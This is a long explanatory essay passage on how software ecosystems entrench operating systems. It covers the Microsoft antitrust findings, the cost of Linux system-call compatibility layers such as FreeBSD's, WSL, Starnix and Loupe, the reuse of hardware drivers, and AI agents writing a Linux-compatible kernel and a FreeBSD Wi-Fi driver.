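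Apple had far more programs than IBM or Be, but the court thought even 12,000 were too few to make the Mac a realistic alternative for a large share of Windows users. Switching to a Mac also meant buying a new computer. Volunteers wrote much of the software for Linux and didn't need to recover their costs from sales. The court accepted that this freed them from the usual pressure to write for Windows, but doubted there were enough of them to produce and maintain the range of programs that ordinary users wanted.

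Microsoft's economist, Richard Schmalensee, drew the opposite conclusion from Linux. Linux Today's *Summary of Written Testimony of Microsoft Witness Professor Richard L.Schmalensee* quotes his view that Linux's growth showed "exceedingly low barriers to entry" in software. Linux does show that a new system can attract millions of users without a large company behind it. But most of them ran it on servers, where it could run existing Unix programs and the shortage of desktop programs hardly mattered.

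### Did the rivals lose for other reasons?

The court's figures show that systems with few programs had few users, but a bad product would also have few of both. This was the central objection of Stan Liebowitz, the critic of the QWERTY story, who argued in *Windows and the "Applications Barrier to Entry"* (2000) that OS/2 and the Mac failed because of price, quality and bad business decisions. OS/2 started with plenty of developers, but it cost more than Windows, needed a more powerful computer, often crashed during installation and didn't work with many printers and video cards. Apple charged high prices and refused to let its system run on other companies' machines.

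Liebowitz also pointed out that Windows itself once had no programs or users. Its first two versions flopped, and the third took over the market because it was the first that worked well. Cars likewise spread even though there were no petrol stations at first, and people moved from records to CDs. According to Liebowitz, entrepreneurs in each case had a strong incentive to bring the two sides together, and there was "not a single known example" of a superior newcomer failing because nobody had done so.

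The objection about OS/2 is good because if the system had developers at the start and lost them later, a shortage of programs can't have been the original problem. OS/2's poor support for printers and video cards is less clearly a separate cause, because hardware makers also prefer to write drivers for systems with many users. Still, the court didn't show that OS/2 was the better system, so its failure is weak evidence that the barrier kept out a better product.

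The comparison with early Windows is less convincing. Windows began as a layer on top of MS-DOS, Microsoft's earlier system, so people who tried it could keep using their MS-DOS programs. Windows 95 and 98 could also run programs written for older versions. Microsoft therefore got past the barrier largely by staying compatible, which was much harder for a company that didn't own the old system. Early motorists could buy fuel from pharmacies and general stores, and a household with a new CD player could keep its record player. People who adopted early Windows, cars or CD players all gave up less than a Windows user who moved to OS/2.

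The claim that no superior newcomer has ever failed in this way depends on what "superior" means. If a system must already have the programs people need to count as superior, then by definition the applications barrier can't defeat a superior system. If programs don't count, someone has to show that a rival was better in other respects, and neither side did that for the systems in the trial.

### Were there really 70,000 programs?

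The economist Richard McKenzie disputed the court's best-known figure, 70,000 Windows programs, in a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. He argued that the great majority of these programs had never been distinct products, no longer existed or were completely out of date. McCullagh (2000), in *Cato report disputes Judge Jackson's figures, from NYT*, reproduced a newspaper summary of the paper, which put the number of Windows programs in use at probably fewer than 10,000. Most users had no more than a handful. Microsoft hadn't disputed the court's figure at the trial.

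A lower total makes the barrier look smaller. At a hypothetical $400,000 per port, porting 70,000 programs would cost $28 billion, while porting 10,000 would cost $4 billion, which a very large company might consider paying. But the recount doesn't show how far behind the rivals were, since their totals could also have included duplicates and dead products.

In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit agreed with the District Court that people want programs they might need later, a choice of products for each task, and prompt new versions of the ones they like, as well as the few programs they need now. It rejected Microsoft's argument on appeal, which was roughly that each user needs only a few programs.

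A new system can have most of the programs the average user needs and still meet all the needs of only a few users, because different users need different programs. Suppose that everyone needs the same four programs and one of 2,000 specialised programs, depending on their job, and that each specialised program has an equal share of users. If a rival system has the four common programs and 200 of the specialised ones, the average user would find 82% of what they need on it, but only 10% of users would find everything. Each additional port would satisfy one more user in 2,000, so few developers would expect to recover their costs.

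"A handful" may also be too low. The security firm Secunia later counted an average of 76 programs from 27 suppliers on private PCs in the United States, according to Information Security Buzz. People don't need everything they have installed, so the number they would need on a new system is probably between a handful and 76. Even if a user needs only five programs, a system with 95% coverage has a 23% chance of lacking at least one, again assuming independence.

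McKenzie's recount is therefore a good reason to distrust 70,000 as a measure of the barrier, but it doesn't show that the barrier was low. The share of users who could find everything they needed on a rival system would be a better measure, but the court didn't have that figure.

### The barrier and Microsoft's unlawful conduct

US law allows a company to have a monopoly but forbids it to gain or keep one by excluding rivals through means other than a better product or good business judgment. The Court of Appeals therefore had to consider Microsoft's power and behaviour separately.

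On power, it upheld the District Court's finding in full. Microsoft had argued that the barrier was just a reflection of the popularity of Windows. The judges accepted that Windows might have won its position fairly, but held that the barrier now protected it "irrespective of quality". Microsoft also said that it had paid to attract developers just as any newcomer must. The judges replied that when it launched MS-DOS and the first version of Windows, it hadn't faced a rival with anything like the installed base that Windows had since acquired. (Microsoft later met the barrier from the other side, with Windows Phone.)

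On behaviour, the results were mixed. The Court of Appeals found that Microsoft had broken the law in several ways, including these:

- It prohibited PC makers from removing the icons for Internet Explorer, its web browser, and from changing the startup sequence, which many of them had used to promote internet services that often came with a rival browser.
- It made agreements that required software companies to use its own version of Java, a system for running the same program on different kinds of computer, as the default.
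- It misled developers into writing Java programs that would run only on Windows.
- It threatened the chip maker Intel to stop it from helping Java.

But the judges found that it was not unlawful for Microsoft to create a faster version of Java that was incompatible with the original. They also reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise the browser market, sent the question of whether it had illegally tied its browser to Windows back to the lower court, and cancelled the order to split the company in two.

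The applications barrier came from the separate decisions of many users and developers, and it would have existed even if Microsoft had broken no law. Microsoft's unlawful acts mattered because they held back software that might have lowered the barrier, but nobody knows how much difference they made. The District Court found too little evidence that browsers and Java would already have produced real competition without Microsoft's interference. To establish causation, the Court of Appeals required only that such conduct could reasonably contribute to keeping a monopoly, a test it called "rather edentulous", meaning toothless.

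### Browsers as a layer above the operating system

Most desktop programs call the application programming interfaces (APIs) of one particular operating system, which are the functions it provides to programs. A program that runs in a web browser calls the browser's functions instead. The Windows and Mac versions of the browser each turn the same request into calls to their own operating system, so the program's maker doesn't need to know which system the user has.

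Running programs in a browser greatly reduces the amount of porting. If the makers of 1,000 ordinary programs want to reach users of three operating systems, they need 3,000 versions in total. If all the programs run in a browser, they need 1,000, and the browser's maker needs three versions of the browser.

A browser could also gain users more easily than a rival operating system, because people could install it on Windows and keep their other programs. Netscape's Navigator, released in December 1994, quickly became the most popular browser, and by the District Court's count Netscape ported it to more than fifteen operating systems. Java programs could also run on different systems, because they are translated into an intermediate code and each type of computer has its own "virtual machine" to run that code. Netscape agreed to include Java with every copy of Navigator, which put it on many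 Windows PCs without Microsoft's help.

*Direct Testimony of Frederick R. Warren-Boulton*, by an economist for the government, argued that such software was a more likely long-term threat to Microsoft than any competing operating system. Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, had already warned executives in May 1995 that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system", which would leave Windows competing on its own quality and price.

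The threat was still mostly potential at the time of the trial. Navigator and Java together offered fewer than 1,000 functions, compared with nearly 10,000 in Windows 98, so developers couldn't yet write a full-featured office program that relied on them alone. Microsoft also gained control of the browser layer. According to *An Analysis of the Government's Economic Case in U.S. v. Microsoft*, Microsoft's share of browser use rose from less than 10% in early 1996 to just under 70% by June 2000.

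Web programs still kept spreading. In a 2007 declaration in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation*, an expert described growing use of internet programs that didn't depend on the PC's operating system, and argued that they affected the applications barrier. But installed programs still did important things that web programs couldn't, as Howell, Hunt and colleagues noted in *Living Dangerously* (2010), a Microsoft Research report.

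Even a partial move to the browser helps a new system in the coverage calculation. Suppose that 15 of a user's 20 programs now run in a browser. A new system with a good browser can run those 15, and the chance that it also has the other five is 0.95⁵, or 77%, compared with 36% when all 20 need a port. If only two programs need a port, the chance is 90%.

A new system still needs a browser, and a modern browser is one of the largest programs on a desktop computer. The system's developers must port one, keep it up to date and make sure that websites work in it. The web has helped Mac OS and Linux, which already had browsers, more than it has helped systems with only a few developers. Even so, most desktops still run Windows, so either the programs outside the browser matter a great deal or other obstacles keep people from switching.

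A rival could instead imitate the old system closely enough to run the old system's programs unchanged. In 1999, the District Court thought this "virtually impossible" for Windows, because IBM had tried and failed and Microsoft kept adding functions that a rival would have to copy.

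## What it costs to run Linux programs on a different system

Linux is much easier to imitate than Windows. Anyone can read its source code and copy its libraries, and its programs request services from the kernel through a few hundred numbered system calls. A new system can handle those calls with a compatibility layer, software that lets one system run programs built for another. The alternative is to port programs one at a time, which often takes weeks or months per program on a young system, according to Lefeuvre, Gain and colleagues (2024) in *Loupe*.

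The work a compatibility layer takes depends mostly on how many Linux system calls it has to support and how exactly it has to support them. Estimates for the same program differ by a factor of five.

### How a layer answers a system call

FreeBSD can run many Linux programs despite its different call numbers, because its kernel contains a layer for them. When a Linux program closes a file on FreeBSD, this happens:

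1. As the program starts, the kernel finds marks in its file that identify it as a Linux program. It gives the process a second table of system calls, numbered the way Linux numbers them.
2. The program makes call number 3, which is "close" on Linux but "read" on FreeBSD.
3. The kernel looks up 3 in the Linux table and finds a function that closes the file.
4. If a call fails, the layer converts the error number before it returns. "Try again later" is 35 on FreeBSD but 11 on Linux, where 35 means that waiting would cause a deadlock.

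A system call to close a file is easy to translate because both systems can close files. When the new system has no equivalent for a call, the compatibility layer's developers can write the missing function or take a shortcut. They can stub the call, which means returning a "not implemented" error, or fake it, which means reporting success without doing anything.

Both shortcuts often work. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, makes a call to find out how many files it may have open. If the layer stubs that call, Redis assumes a limit of 1,024 and keeps running. The web server Nginx makes a call to keep certain privileges when it changes to another user account, and it quits if the call fails. On a system without such privileges, the layer can fake success and Nginx runs normally.

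Faking a system call can also hide a real problem. HermiTux, a small research system, fakes the call that changes whether a program may write to or execute a region of memory. A program that calls it to make some of its memory read-only will continue as if the protection were in place.

### Counting the calls that programs contain

In *A Study of Modern Linux API Usage and Compatibility* (2016), Tsai, Jain and colleagues examined all 30,976 packages in the software repository of Ubuntu 15.04, a popular version of Linux. They disassembled the compiled programs and recorded every system call the code could reach. They combined these records with a voluntary survey of the packages installed on about 2.9 million Ubuntu and Debian systems.

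They defined two measures. The importance of a call is the probability that a randomly chosen installation has at least one program that requires it. Suppose that only two programs use some call, and that 30% of installations have one of them and 20% have the other. If people install them independently, the importance of the call is

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.44.

The other measure, weighted completeness, applies to a whole system. It is the share of the programs on a typical installation that should work, assuming a program works if the system supports every call it contains. Suppose there are three programs, found on 100%, 60% and 40% of installations. The average installation has two of them. A layer that runs only the first two programs has a weighted completeness of (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 80%.

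Tsai and colleagues ranked the calls by importance and calculated how completeness would rise if a developer added them in that order:

| Calls supported | Programs on a typical installation that should work |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1% |
| 81 | 11% |
| 145 | 50% |
| 202 | 91% |
| 272 | 100% |

Implementing only the first 40 system calls lets almost no programs run, because nearly every program needs other calls as well as these. Each call from the 81st to the 202nd lets about another 0.7% of programs run. For the last 70 calls, the gain falls to about 0.13% each.

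Later papers sometimes misstate what these percentages mean. *ZeroOS* (2025), for example, gives 81 as the number of system calls needed by the 10% most popular applications. The 81 calls are actually enough for about a tenth of what a typical user has installed, popular or not. The difference matters because *ZeroOS* describes a small system for running programs inside software that can prove it computed a result correctly, and every extra call is a burden there.

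Even at 91%, nearly every user would have at least one program that didn't work. Tsai and colleagues found 224 calls that practically every installation needs for at least one program, and a layer with 202 calls must lack at least 22 of them. As with the rivals to Windows, supporting most of the average user's programs is much easier than supporting all of any one user's. But the survey recorded what people had installed, and some of the broken programs would be ones their owners never open.

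### Why the number of calls can mislead

Tsai, Jain and Donald Porter, who co-wrote the 2016 study, had also worked on Graphene, which runs a Linux program on top of a library that supplies most of the kernel's functions. Graphene supported 143 system calls, and its weighted completeness was 0.42%. Adding two calls that control how the kernel schedules processes would have raised it to 21.1%.

The jump is so large because a single missing call rules a program out. Many programs contained the two scheduling calls and needed nothing else that Graphene lacked, so adding those two calls made Graphene support all of them at once. The choice of calls matters as much as the number. The best 145 calls would have reached 50%. FreeBSD's layer had 225 calls in 2016 but scored only 62.3%, while the best 202 would have scored 91%.

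A score of 0.42% also shows how strict the test is. Graphene could already run web servers and shell scripts.

In another respect the test is too lenient, because some system calls cover many different operations. A program uses ioctl to operate a device, and includes a code that specifies the operation, such as reading a terminal's settings. Linux 3.19, the version in the study, defined 320 system calls and 635 ioctl codes, and drivers can add more. A layer can therefore count as supporting ioctl while lacking nearly all the operations that programs use it for.

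Fortunately for developers, most of the codes are rare. Practically every installation needs 52 of the ioctl codes, along with 11 codes for a similar call named fcntl and nine for one named prctl, which makes 72. (The study's abstract says that every installation needs 208, but that total seems to include ioctl codes that as few as 1% of installations need.)

Linux also provides information through pseudo-files, which look like files but have no data on any disk. It uses them less thoroughly than Plan 9 does, but often enough to make work for anyone who imitates Linux. For example, /proc/cpuinfo describes the processor as text, and a compatibility layer has to produce the same text in the same format. Tsai and colleagues found the name /proc/cpuinfo written into 439 compiled programs and libraries, and /dev/null, which discards anything written to it, in 3,324.

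Calls such as ioctl can make it hard to run one system's programs on another, even when the two are closely related. Android and Apple's iOS both provide much of POSIX, the standard set of Unix functions, so the builders of Cycada, a layer for running iOS apps on Android, expected a fairly simple job. *POSIX Abstractions in Modern Operating Systems* (Atlidakis, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) calls the work "a herculean task". iOS apps depended heavily on ioctl, whose codes differ from system to system and often lack a clear definition. Cycada's builders gave up on translating at that level and instead translated calls to the graphics and sound libraries.

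Atlidakis and colleagues then measured how programs on Android, Ubuntu and Apple's OS X use POSIX. On Android, ioctl made up only 0.5% of the recorded POSIX calls but took 16% of their processor time, more than any other function. They also found that developers now write mostly for frameworks, which are large, system-specific libraries that handle tasks such as graphics, storage and messages between programs. The frameworks on the three systems solve similar problems in incompatible ways. A new system that supports only POSIX can therefore run many older Unix tools once they are recompiled, but few modern phone or desktop apps.

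### Counting the calls that programs need

Lefeuvre and colleagues thought the 2016 study made compatibility look much harder than it is. Code analysis includes every call a program could ever make, even in options nobody turns on and in code for rare errors. Their tool, Loupe, runs the program instead. The user supplies a test, such as a benchmark or the program's own test suite, and Loupe goes through these steps:

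1. It runs the test once and records the system calls the program makes.
2. For each of those calls, it runs the test again with that call stubbed, and once more with it faked.
3. It marks a call as required if the test fails both times.
4. It runs the test a final time with all the workable shortcuts in place, in case some of them fail in combination.

Redis makes 68 different calls during its test suite, so one analysis takes 2 + 2 × 68 = 138 runs, and Loupe normally repeats the analysis three times. A quick check of Nginx takes about four minutes, while the test suite of the SQLite database takes more than a day.

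For Redis, the estimate depends enormously on the method:

| How one counts | System calls |
|---|---|
| All calls found in the compiled code | 103 |
| Calls made during the test suite | 68 |
| Calls required to pass the test suite | 42 |
| Calls required to run the benchmark | 20 |

Tsai and colleagues found that a compatibility layer needs to support about 40 system calls to run the simplest programs. Lefeuvre and colleagues recorded a program that only prints "Hello, world!" and found that it used 13 different system calls with the usual Linux library, and six with a smaller library built into the program.

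They also estimated how much work their method could have saved the developers of OSv, an experimental system that ran 62 Linux applications. Supporting half of them would have required 37 calls with Loupe's guidance, compared with an estimated 92 by the route the developers took. The abstract wrongly applies these figures to all 62. The 92 figure was reconstructed from the dates when each application's folder appeared in OSv's repository, and it assumes the developers took every possible shortcut.

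Much of the saving comes from the order of work. Loupe starts with the 31 applications that need the fewest new calls, while OSv's developers presumably started with the ones they cared about. Supporting all 62 applications should take about the same calls in either order, since both approaches allow the same shortcuts. Loupe therefore helps a project show results early, but the figures aren't evidence that the finished layer would be less than half the size.

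The number of required calls also rises quickly with the range of programs and the thoroughness of the tests. Redis's benchmark needs 20 calls, but Lefeuvre and colleagues found that their full set of 116 applications needs 148. Unikraft is a small system that developers combine with a single application. Its documentation, *Compatibility*, reports that five popular server programs together need 37 calls for their benchmarks and 78 for their test suites.

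Neither method measures exactly how much work is needed. Code analysis overcounts the calls a layer must support because programs contain a lot of code that they rarely run. It also misses some calls. Tsai and colleagues couldn't identify the call at 4% of the places where programs made one, left out libraries that programs load while running, and had no data on commercial software that people get outside the repository. They also assumed that a call works correctly in every case once a layer supports it.

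Loupe undercounts the calls a program needs when its tests leave out some of the program's features. If a layer fakes the pipe2 call, Redis still passes its benchmark but can no longer save its data to disk. Stubbing the "write" call made Nginx 15% faster, because Nginx stopped logging visitors. When Lefeuvre and colleagues disabled "close" for Redis, the benchmark still ran, but the number of open files rose eightfold. A user would eventually notice all three problems. In addition, many of the 116 applications are servers, so the results are of little use for judging desktop programs that depend on graphics and sound.

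Lefeuvre and colleagues accept most of this. They call the shortcuts a "necessary evil" of early development and say a finished system should aim to support the calls that code analysis identifies. So 20 calls is a fair estimate for a research group that wants to publish a Redis benchmark. A company that promises customers their software will work should plan for closer to 272, plus the common ioctl codes and pseudo-files.

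The Linux system calls that a different system must support change slowly. Lefeuvre and colleagues built an old version of Nginx with a Linux library from 2003 and again with one from 2020. It made 48 kinds of system call with the old library and 51 with the new one, and they counted only eight that would have required new work over those 17 years. The District Court, by contrast, described Microsoft as continually adding functions to Windows that a rival would have to copy.

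### Layers in use

Some developers translate Linux's calls into those of their own system, and others run a copy of Linux itself. Microsoft has tried both.

In 2016 Microsoft added the Windows Subsystem for Linux to Windows 10. In version 1, a component inside the Windows kernel received each system call from a Linux program and carried it out with Windows functions. Programs that handled thousands of small files were slow, because opening a file takes more work on Windows than on Linux. Some programs, including the container software Docker, didn't run at all because version 1 lacked the kernel features they used. Version 2, announced in 2019, runs a real Linux kernel in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside Windows. It became the default, although Microsoft kept version 1 available. Microsoft released most of the subsystem's code as open source in 2025.

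This is good evidence that translation takes a lot of work to finish. Microsoft had plenty of engineers and could change its own kernel, but it still decided that running Linux was the best way to match its behavior. The 2016 study also supports this, since its two best scores, 99.3% and 93.1%, belonged to L4Linux and User-Mode Linux, which are both modified versions of Linux. However, a second kernel takes up memory, and programs work more slowly with files on the Windows side. The subsystem also helped keep Windows entrenched, since programmers who needed Linux tools no longer had to leave Windows to get them.

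FreeBSD still translates Linux system calls. Its translation layer supplies only what the Linux kernel would, so users also install a set of Linux libraries. Tsai and colleagues recommended that FreeBSD add inotify calls, which tell a program when a file changes, and timerfd calls, which provide timers. FreeBSD has since added both, with inotify arriving in version 15 in late 2025. The score of 62.3% is therefore out of date, but nobody seems to have repeated the measurement.

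Starnix is the layer that runs Linux programs on Fuchsia, an operating system that Google built around a new kernel unrelated to Unix. When a Linux program makes a system call, the kernel passes control to Starnix, an ordinary program outside the kernel, which carries out the call using Fuchsia's own services. This makes a fault in Starnix less dangerous than a fault in a layer inside the kernel, but the extra step makes each call slower. Google's gVisor also handles Linux calls in a separate program, although its purpose is to isolate programs on Linux servers.

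Lefeuvre and colleagues examined Starnix and two other layers in about 2023, and checked which of 15 popular server programs each could run. The table puts their results beside two from the 2016 study:

| Layer | Linux calls supported | Estimated compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| Kerla, a hobby kernel | 58 | 4 of 15 server programs |
| Fuchsia's Starnix | 152 | 10 of 15 server programs |
| Unikraft | 174 | 12 of 15 server programs |
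| Graphene, 2016 | 143 | 0.42% of programs on a typical installation |
| FreeBSD 10.2 | 225 | 62.3% of programs on a typical installation |

Starnix needed full versions of only six more Linux calls, and shortcuts for some others, to run all 15 programs. Its Linux support was already good enough for many servers. But Google has used Fuchsia mainly on its Nest Hub smart displays, and it doesn't appear in the phone sales figures for 2026. Missing Linux calls are unlikely to be the main reason for that absence, since a phone maker would care much more about Android apps and hardware.

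Developers of specialised layers often leave out many Linux system calls. Graphene, now called Gramine, supported 169 calls in 2025, according to *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers* (2025), or 26 more than in 2016. Occlum and Mystikos, which likewise run Linux programs in memory that the rest of the computer can't read, supported 158 and 179. Their developers have probably found that their users' programs have little need for the remaining calls.

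### Ginux, a kernel written by an AI agent

Building a first version has recently come to take much less work. On 27 October 2026, Gregory Kurtzer's *Ginux* described a new kernel that an AI agent had written in 11 days under his direction. Kurtzer co-founded CentOS and later started Rocky Linux, both widely used versions of Linux for servers. Ginux shares no code with the Linux kernel, but it handles Linux system calls and can boot Rocky Linux 10 far enough for a user to log in.

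The agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol as one continuous task. It produced about 139,000 lines of code and tests, according to Linuxiac's *CentOS Founder Builds Linux-Compatible Rust Kernel with AI in Just 11 Days* (2026). Kurtzer chose the architecture, set the milestones and decided what counted as a pass. The agent wrote code, started the kernel, ran the tests, diagnosed failures and tried again. *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts the cost of using the model at about $8,000, which doesn't include Kurtzer's own time.

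Ginux supports most Linux system calls only partly. Linux 6.12 has 375 system calls on ordinary Intel and AMD machines, up from 320 in the version that Tsai and colleagues studied. According to TechSpot's *CentOS co-founder creates a Linux-compatible kernel in just 11 days* (2026), Ginux implements 82 of them fully and 245 partly, and deliberately rejects the other 48. Partial support is often enough. Lefeuvre and colleagues found, for example, that programs used only three of the 16 features of one common call for setting limits. But nobody can tell from these totals what share of Linux programs would run on Ginux, because the overall figures in both the Tsai and Lefeuvre studies treat each call as either present or absent.

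Ginux was also fairly fast. On short tests of the processor, memory and threads, it was at most about 20% faster or slower than Linux. It started Rocky Linux in 12.9 seconds, compared with 42.6 for Linux, but the comparison favored Ginux because it was already loaded and had its files in memory.

The system is far from ready to replace Linux on servers. Prakash (2026) reports in *Rocky Linux Creator Built a New "Not Linux" Kernel in 11 Days* that it runs only in a virtual machine and doesn't support physical hardware, graphics chips or modern solid-state disks. Nobody has independently audited its security, and its networking, file systems and limits on resource use still need a lot of work. Kurtzer said that compatibility, security, hardware support, standards, community and long-term maintenance "remain the real moat" around Linux.

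AI will probably make some of those easier too, and GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't even OpenAI's latest model at the time. An agent can check compatibility by running the same program on Linux and on the new kernel and comparing the results. Running Rocky Linux exposed bugs that the project's own tests had missed. But the check has to be thorough. Kurtzer warned that many failures produced believable output while breaking Linux's rules, which is the same danger as a faked call that nobody notices. Faster programming helps only indirectly with winning hardware makers' support and the trust of organisations that expect to use a kernel for ten years, because both depend on other people's decisions.

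Koistinen (2025), in *Asterinas*, described another new kernel, written, like Ginux, in the programming language Rust and designed from the start to run Linux programs. Supporting Linux's binary interface is now close to a standard starting point for new kernels, a change since Plan 9.

### What a new system loses by imitating Linux

A good compatibility layer removes much of the reason to write programs specially for the new system. In the earlier example, the maker of the circuit simulator needed 200,000 users to recover the $400,000 cost of a port. If the Linux version already runs on the new system, the maker earns most of that money without porting anything. Suppose a native version would win only one extra customer, paying $2,000, for every 10,000 users. The port would then bring in an extra $0.20 per user and wouldn't break even until the system had two million users. Developers faced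 a similar choice with OS/2, which could run many Windows programs.

Developers are slow to adopt new features even on Linux. Tsai and colleagues counted the packages whose code contained older calls and those that contained the newer calls meant to improve on them. For waiting until another process finishes, 61% of packages contained an older call and 0.24% contained its recommended replacement. When a feature existed in both a portable version and one specific to Linux, most developers chose the portable one. For accepting a network connection, 29% of packages contained the portable call and 0.9% contained the Linux-specific one. If developers are this slow to adopt new features on Linux, very few are likely to adopt those of a system with a thousandth of the users.

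A system that imitates Linux also has to copy its mistakes. A call named "access" checks whether a user may open a file, and the program then opens the file with a separate call. An attacker who swaps the file between the two calls can get a privileged program to open something it shouldn't. Linux has a newer, safer alternative, but 74% of packages contained "access" and only 0.6% contained the alternative. If a new kernel left out "access", most Linux programs would fail or need a workaround. Rarely used ioctl codes present a similar problem, because each one that a compatibility layer supports adds code for attackers to probe.

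How much a Linux program gains from running on a new system depends on the system's advantages, some of which require no changes to the program. Ginux, for example, runs groups of unmodified Linux programs in separate "domains", which the project describes as better isolated than ordinary containers. If Ginux turns out to be safer, existing programs will be safer on it too. A compatibility layer on a system like Plan 9 could also turn a Linux program's network calls into operations on the files in /net, so that an unmodified browser could use another machine's connection.

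Other improvements help only if programmers think differently about how they write software. Programs written for Linux, for example, would make almost no use of Plan 9's private name spaces, because programmers couldn't count on having them. If such a feature was the main attraction of a new system, users running mostly Linux programs would get little in return for the work of switching.

Researchers seem to have found compatibility worth its drawbacks. Lefeuvre and colleagues note that when researchers publish a new design that can't run existing applications, a version based on Linux often follows within a few years. The new idea then reaches more users as part of Linux, and the separate system loses one of its selling points.

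An imitator can eventually diverge from the system it copied, as Linux did. Linux began by following Unix's conventions and later added system calls of its own. One of them, epoll_wait, lets a server watch thousands of connections efficiently, and by 2015 practically every Ubuntu installation had a program that required it. Developers used the call because Linux already had many users. A new system that imitates Linux starts with programs to run. To build a large installed base, it has to offer improvements that those programs can use unchanged. Only then can it expect developers to write software that uses its other improvements.

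## Why hardware drivers favour the entrenched system

A compatibility layer lets a new system run existing programs, but the system still needs drivers to operate hardware such as a Wi-Fi chip or a graphics card. The Linux kernel passed 40 million lines of source code in early 2025, counting comments and blank lines, and more than half of it is driver code. Linux's drivers alone are over a hundred times as long as Plan 9's entire main kernel. This comparison exaggerates the difference in effort, because AMD automatically generates several million of those lines, which list hardware addresses for its graphics chips.

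### Why makers write drivers for large systems

A driver controls a device mainly through registers, which are numbered locations on the device that the processor can read and write. To send data, a Wi-Fi driver might put the data in memory, write its address to one register and write to another to start the transmission. Two chips that do the same job can use different registers in a different order, and manufacturers often keep the details secret.

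Two devices with the same name may need different drivers. Schaller (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to reverse engineer hardware*, describes buying a Plustek 8200i film scanner because Linux supported that model. Plustek had since changed the controller chip, and the Linux driver didn't work with the new one. Some kinds of device follow a common standard, so one driver handles nearly all USB memory sticks and another handles most modern solid-state disks. Wi-Fi and graphics chips have no such standard.

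Suppose a maker of Wi-Fi adapters must spend $150,000 a year on a driver for a new system. It earns $5 per adapter, and one user in ten buys one each year. Each user is worth $0.50 a year, so the maker breaks even at 300,000 users. If half of those buyers also use Windows and would have bought the adapter anyway, it needs 600,000. The cost recurs because manufacturers replace their chips every few years. The maker needs a driver for the entrenched system when the device goes on sale, but it can release drivers for small systems later or leave them to volunteers.

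A laptop might contain ten devices that need drivers. If a new system supported each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all ten would work on only about 60% of laptops. But laptops of the same model contain much the same parts, so a small team can choose one model and support it completely. The system's users then need to own or buy that model.

### Linux's changing driver interface

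Linux's developers try hard not to change system calls in ways that break old programs, but in any release they may change the functions inside the kernel that drivers use, for example to reserve memory or register a network device. Kroah-Hartman defends this policy on behalf of the kernel's developers in *The Linux Kernel Driver Interface*.

The layout of the Linux kernel's data in memory depends on the compiler and the options used to build it. A driver compiled for one build may therefore read a value from the wrong place on another. A manufacturer that wanted to distribute only compiled drivers would need a separate version for each kernel in each release of each Linux distribution.

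He also opposes freezing the functions in the source code. Linux's developers have reworked the USB functions at least three times. One change made USB devices faster by letting drivers start a transfer without waiting for the previous one to finish, and another fixed cases where the system could hang. Whoever changes a function also updates every driver in the kernel's source tree that uses it. If the old functions had to stay, developers would need to maintain them alongside the new ones, and authors of new drivers might use the faulty versions by mistake.

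Kroah-Hartman advises driver authors to get their code into the kernel tree, where other people will fix and update it and every distribution will ship it. He says Linux supports more devices "out of the box" than any other system, and takes this as a sign the policy works. This is weak evidence, because Windows keeps its driver interfaces working for years and manufacturers supply Windows drivers for nearly everything they sell for PCs. Google also found the policy troublesome on Android phones, which depend on many drivers outside the kernel tree. It now keeps a set of driver functions stable within each long-term version of Android's kernel.

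The policy makes Linux's drivers easy for developers of other systems to read but hard for them to reuse. Linux's system calls change slowly, but a system that reuses its drivers has to imitate the kernel functions they call, and those can change with each new release, every nine or ten weeks. A small system also can't offer to maintain everyone's drivers for free, as Linux does, because it has too few developers.

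### Two ways to borrow Linux's drivers

FreeBSD's kernel includes a translation library called LinuxKPI. When a Linux driver calls Linux's "kmalloc" function to allocate memory, LinuxKPI's function of the same name gets the memory from FreeBSD. Developers compile the driver's source code with the library and ideally change little else.

The LinuxKPI library has given FreeBSD support for hardware it would otherwise lack. According to FreeBSD's *LinuxKPI 802.11 and Native Wireless Update*, version 14.3, released in 2025, was the first to support 802.11ac, a Wi-Fi standard from 2013. But the drivers need ongoing repair. A later FreeBSD update reports that in early 2026, drivers for two families of Qualcomm chips needed more work before they would compile again. Another update describes a Realtek driver that sometimes crashed the kernel and could send data only at basic speeds, probably because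 LinuxKPI had only begun to support some calls that newer Linux drivers rely on.

Licences can also make it harder for other systems to reuse Linux drivers. Much of Linux is under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release the source code on the same terms. FreeBSD uses a more permissive licence and tries to keep GPL code out of its kernel. The FreeBSD Wiki page *bwn(4)*, about a driver for older Broadcom chips, explains that developers need to rewrite a lot of code from the Linux driver for this reason.

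The other method is to run Linux itself in a small virtual machine and let it operate the device. Wifibox does this for FreeBSD. Its version 0.17, which OpenNET's *Выпуск Wifibox 0.17, окружения для использования WiFi-драйверов Linux во FreeBSD* (2026) describes, works roughly like this:

1. As FreeBSD starts up, it also starts a minimal version of Linux in a virtual machine and gives it direct control of the Wi-Fi card.
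2. Linux loads its own driver and connects to the wireless network with settings from FreeBSD.
3. FreeBSD sends its traffic to the virtual machine over a virtual network connection, and Linux passes it on through the card.

This could work with any Wi-Fi card that Linux supports. Changes to Linux's internal functions don't break the driver, because it comes with a matching kernel. If the driver crashes, it should bring down only the virtual machine. But the computer needs hardware that can safely hand a device over to a virtual machine, and the second operating system takes up memory and needs updates. Setup can also be difficult. joshua.hu's *FreeBSD on MacbookPro 114 A1398* describes getting Wifibox to work on a MacBook after a debugging session with its developer and several bug fixes. The method suits network cards best, because two systems can easily exchange network traffic, while programs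 send much more complicated requests to a graphics driver.

### A FreeBSD Wi-Fi driver written by AI agents

Vladimir Varankin had a 2016 MacBook Pro with a Broadcom BCM4350 Wi-Fi chip, which FreeBSD didn't support. He wanted a native driver instead of Wifibox, and in early 2026 he got one without writing any of the code himself. *How AI Helped One Developer Build a MacBook WiFi Driver for FreeBSD*, by sk, describes the project.

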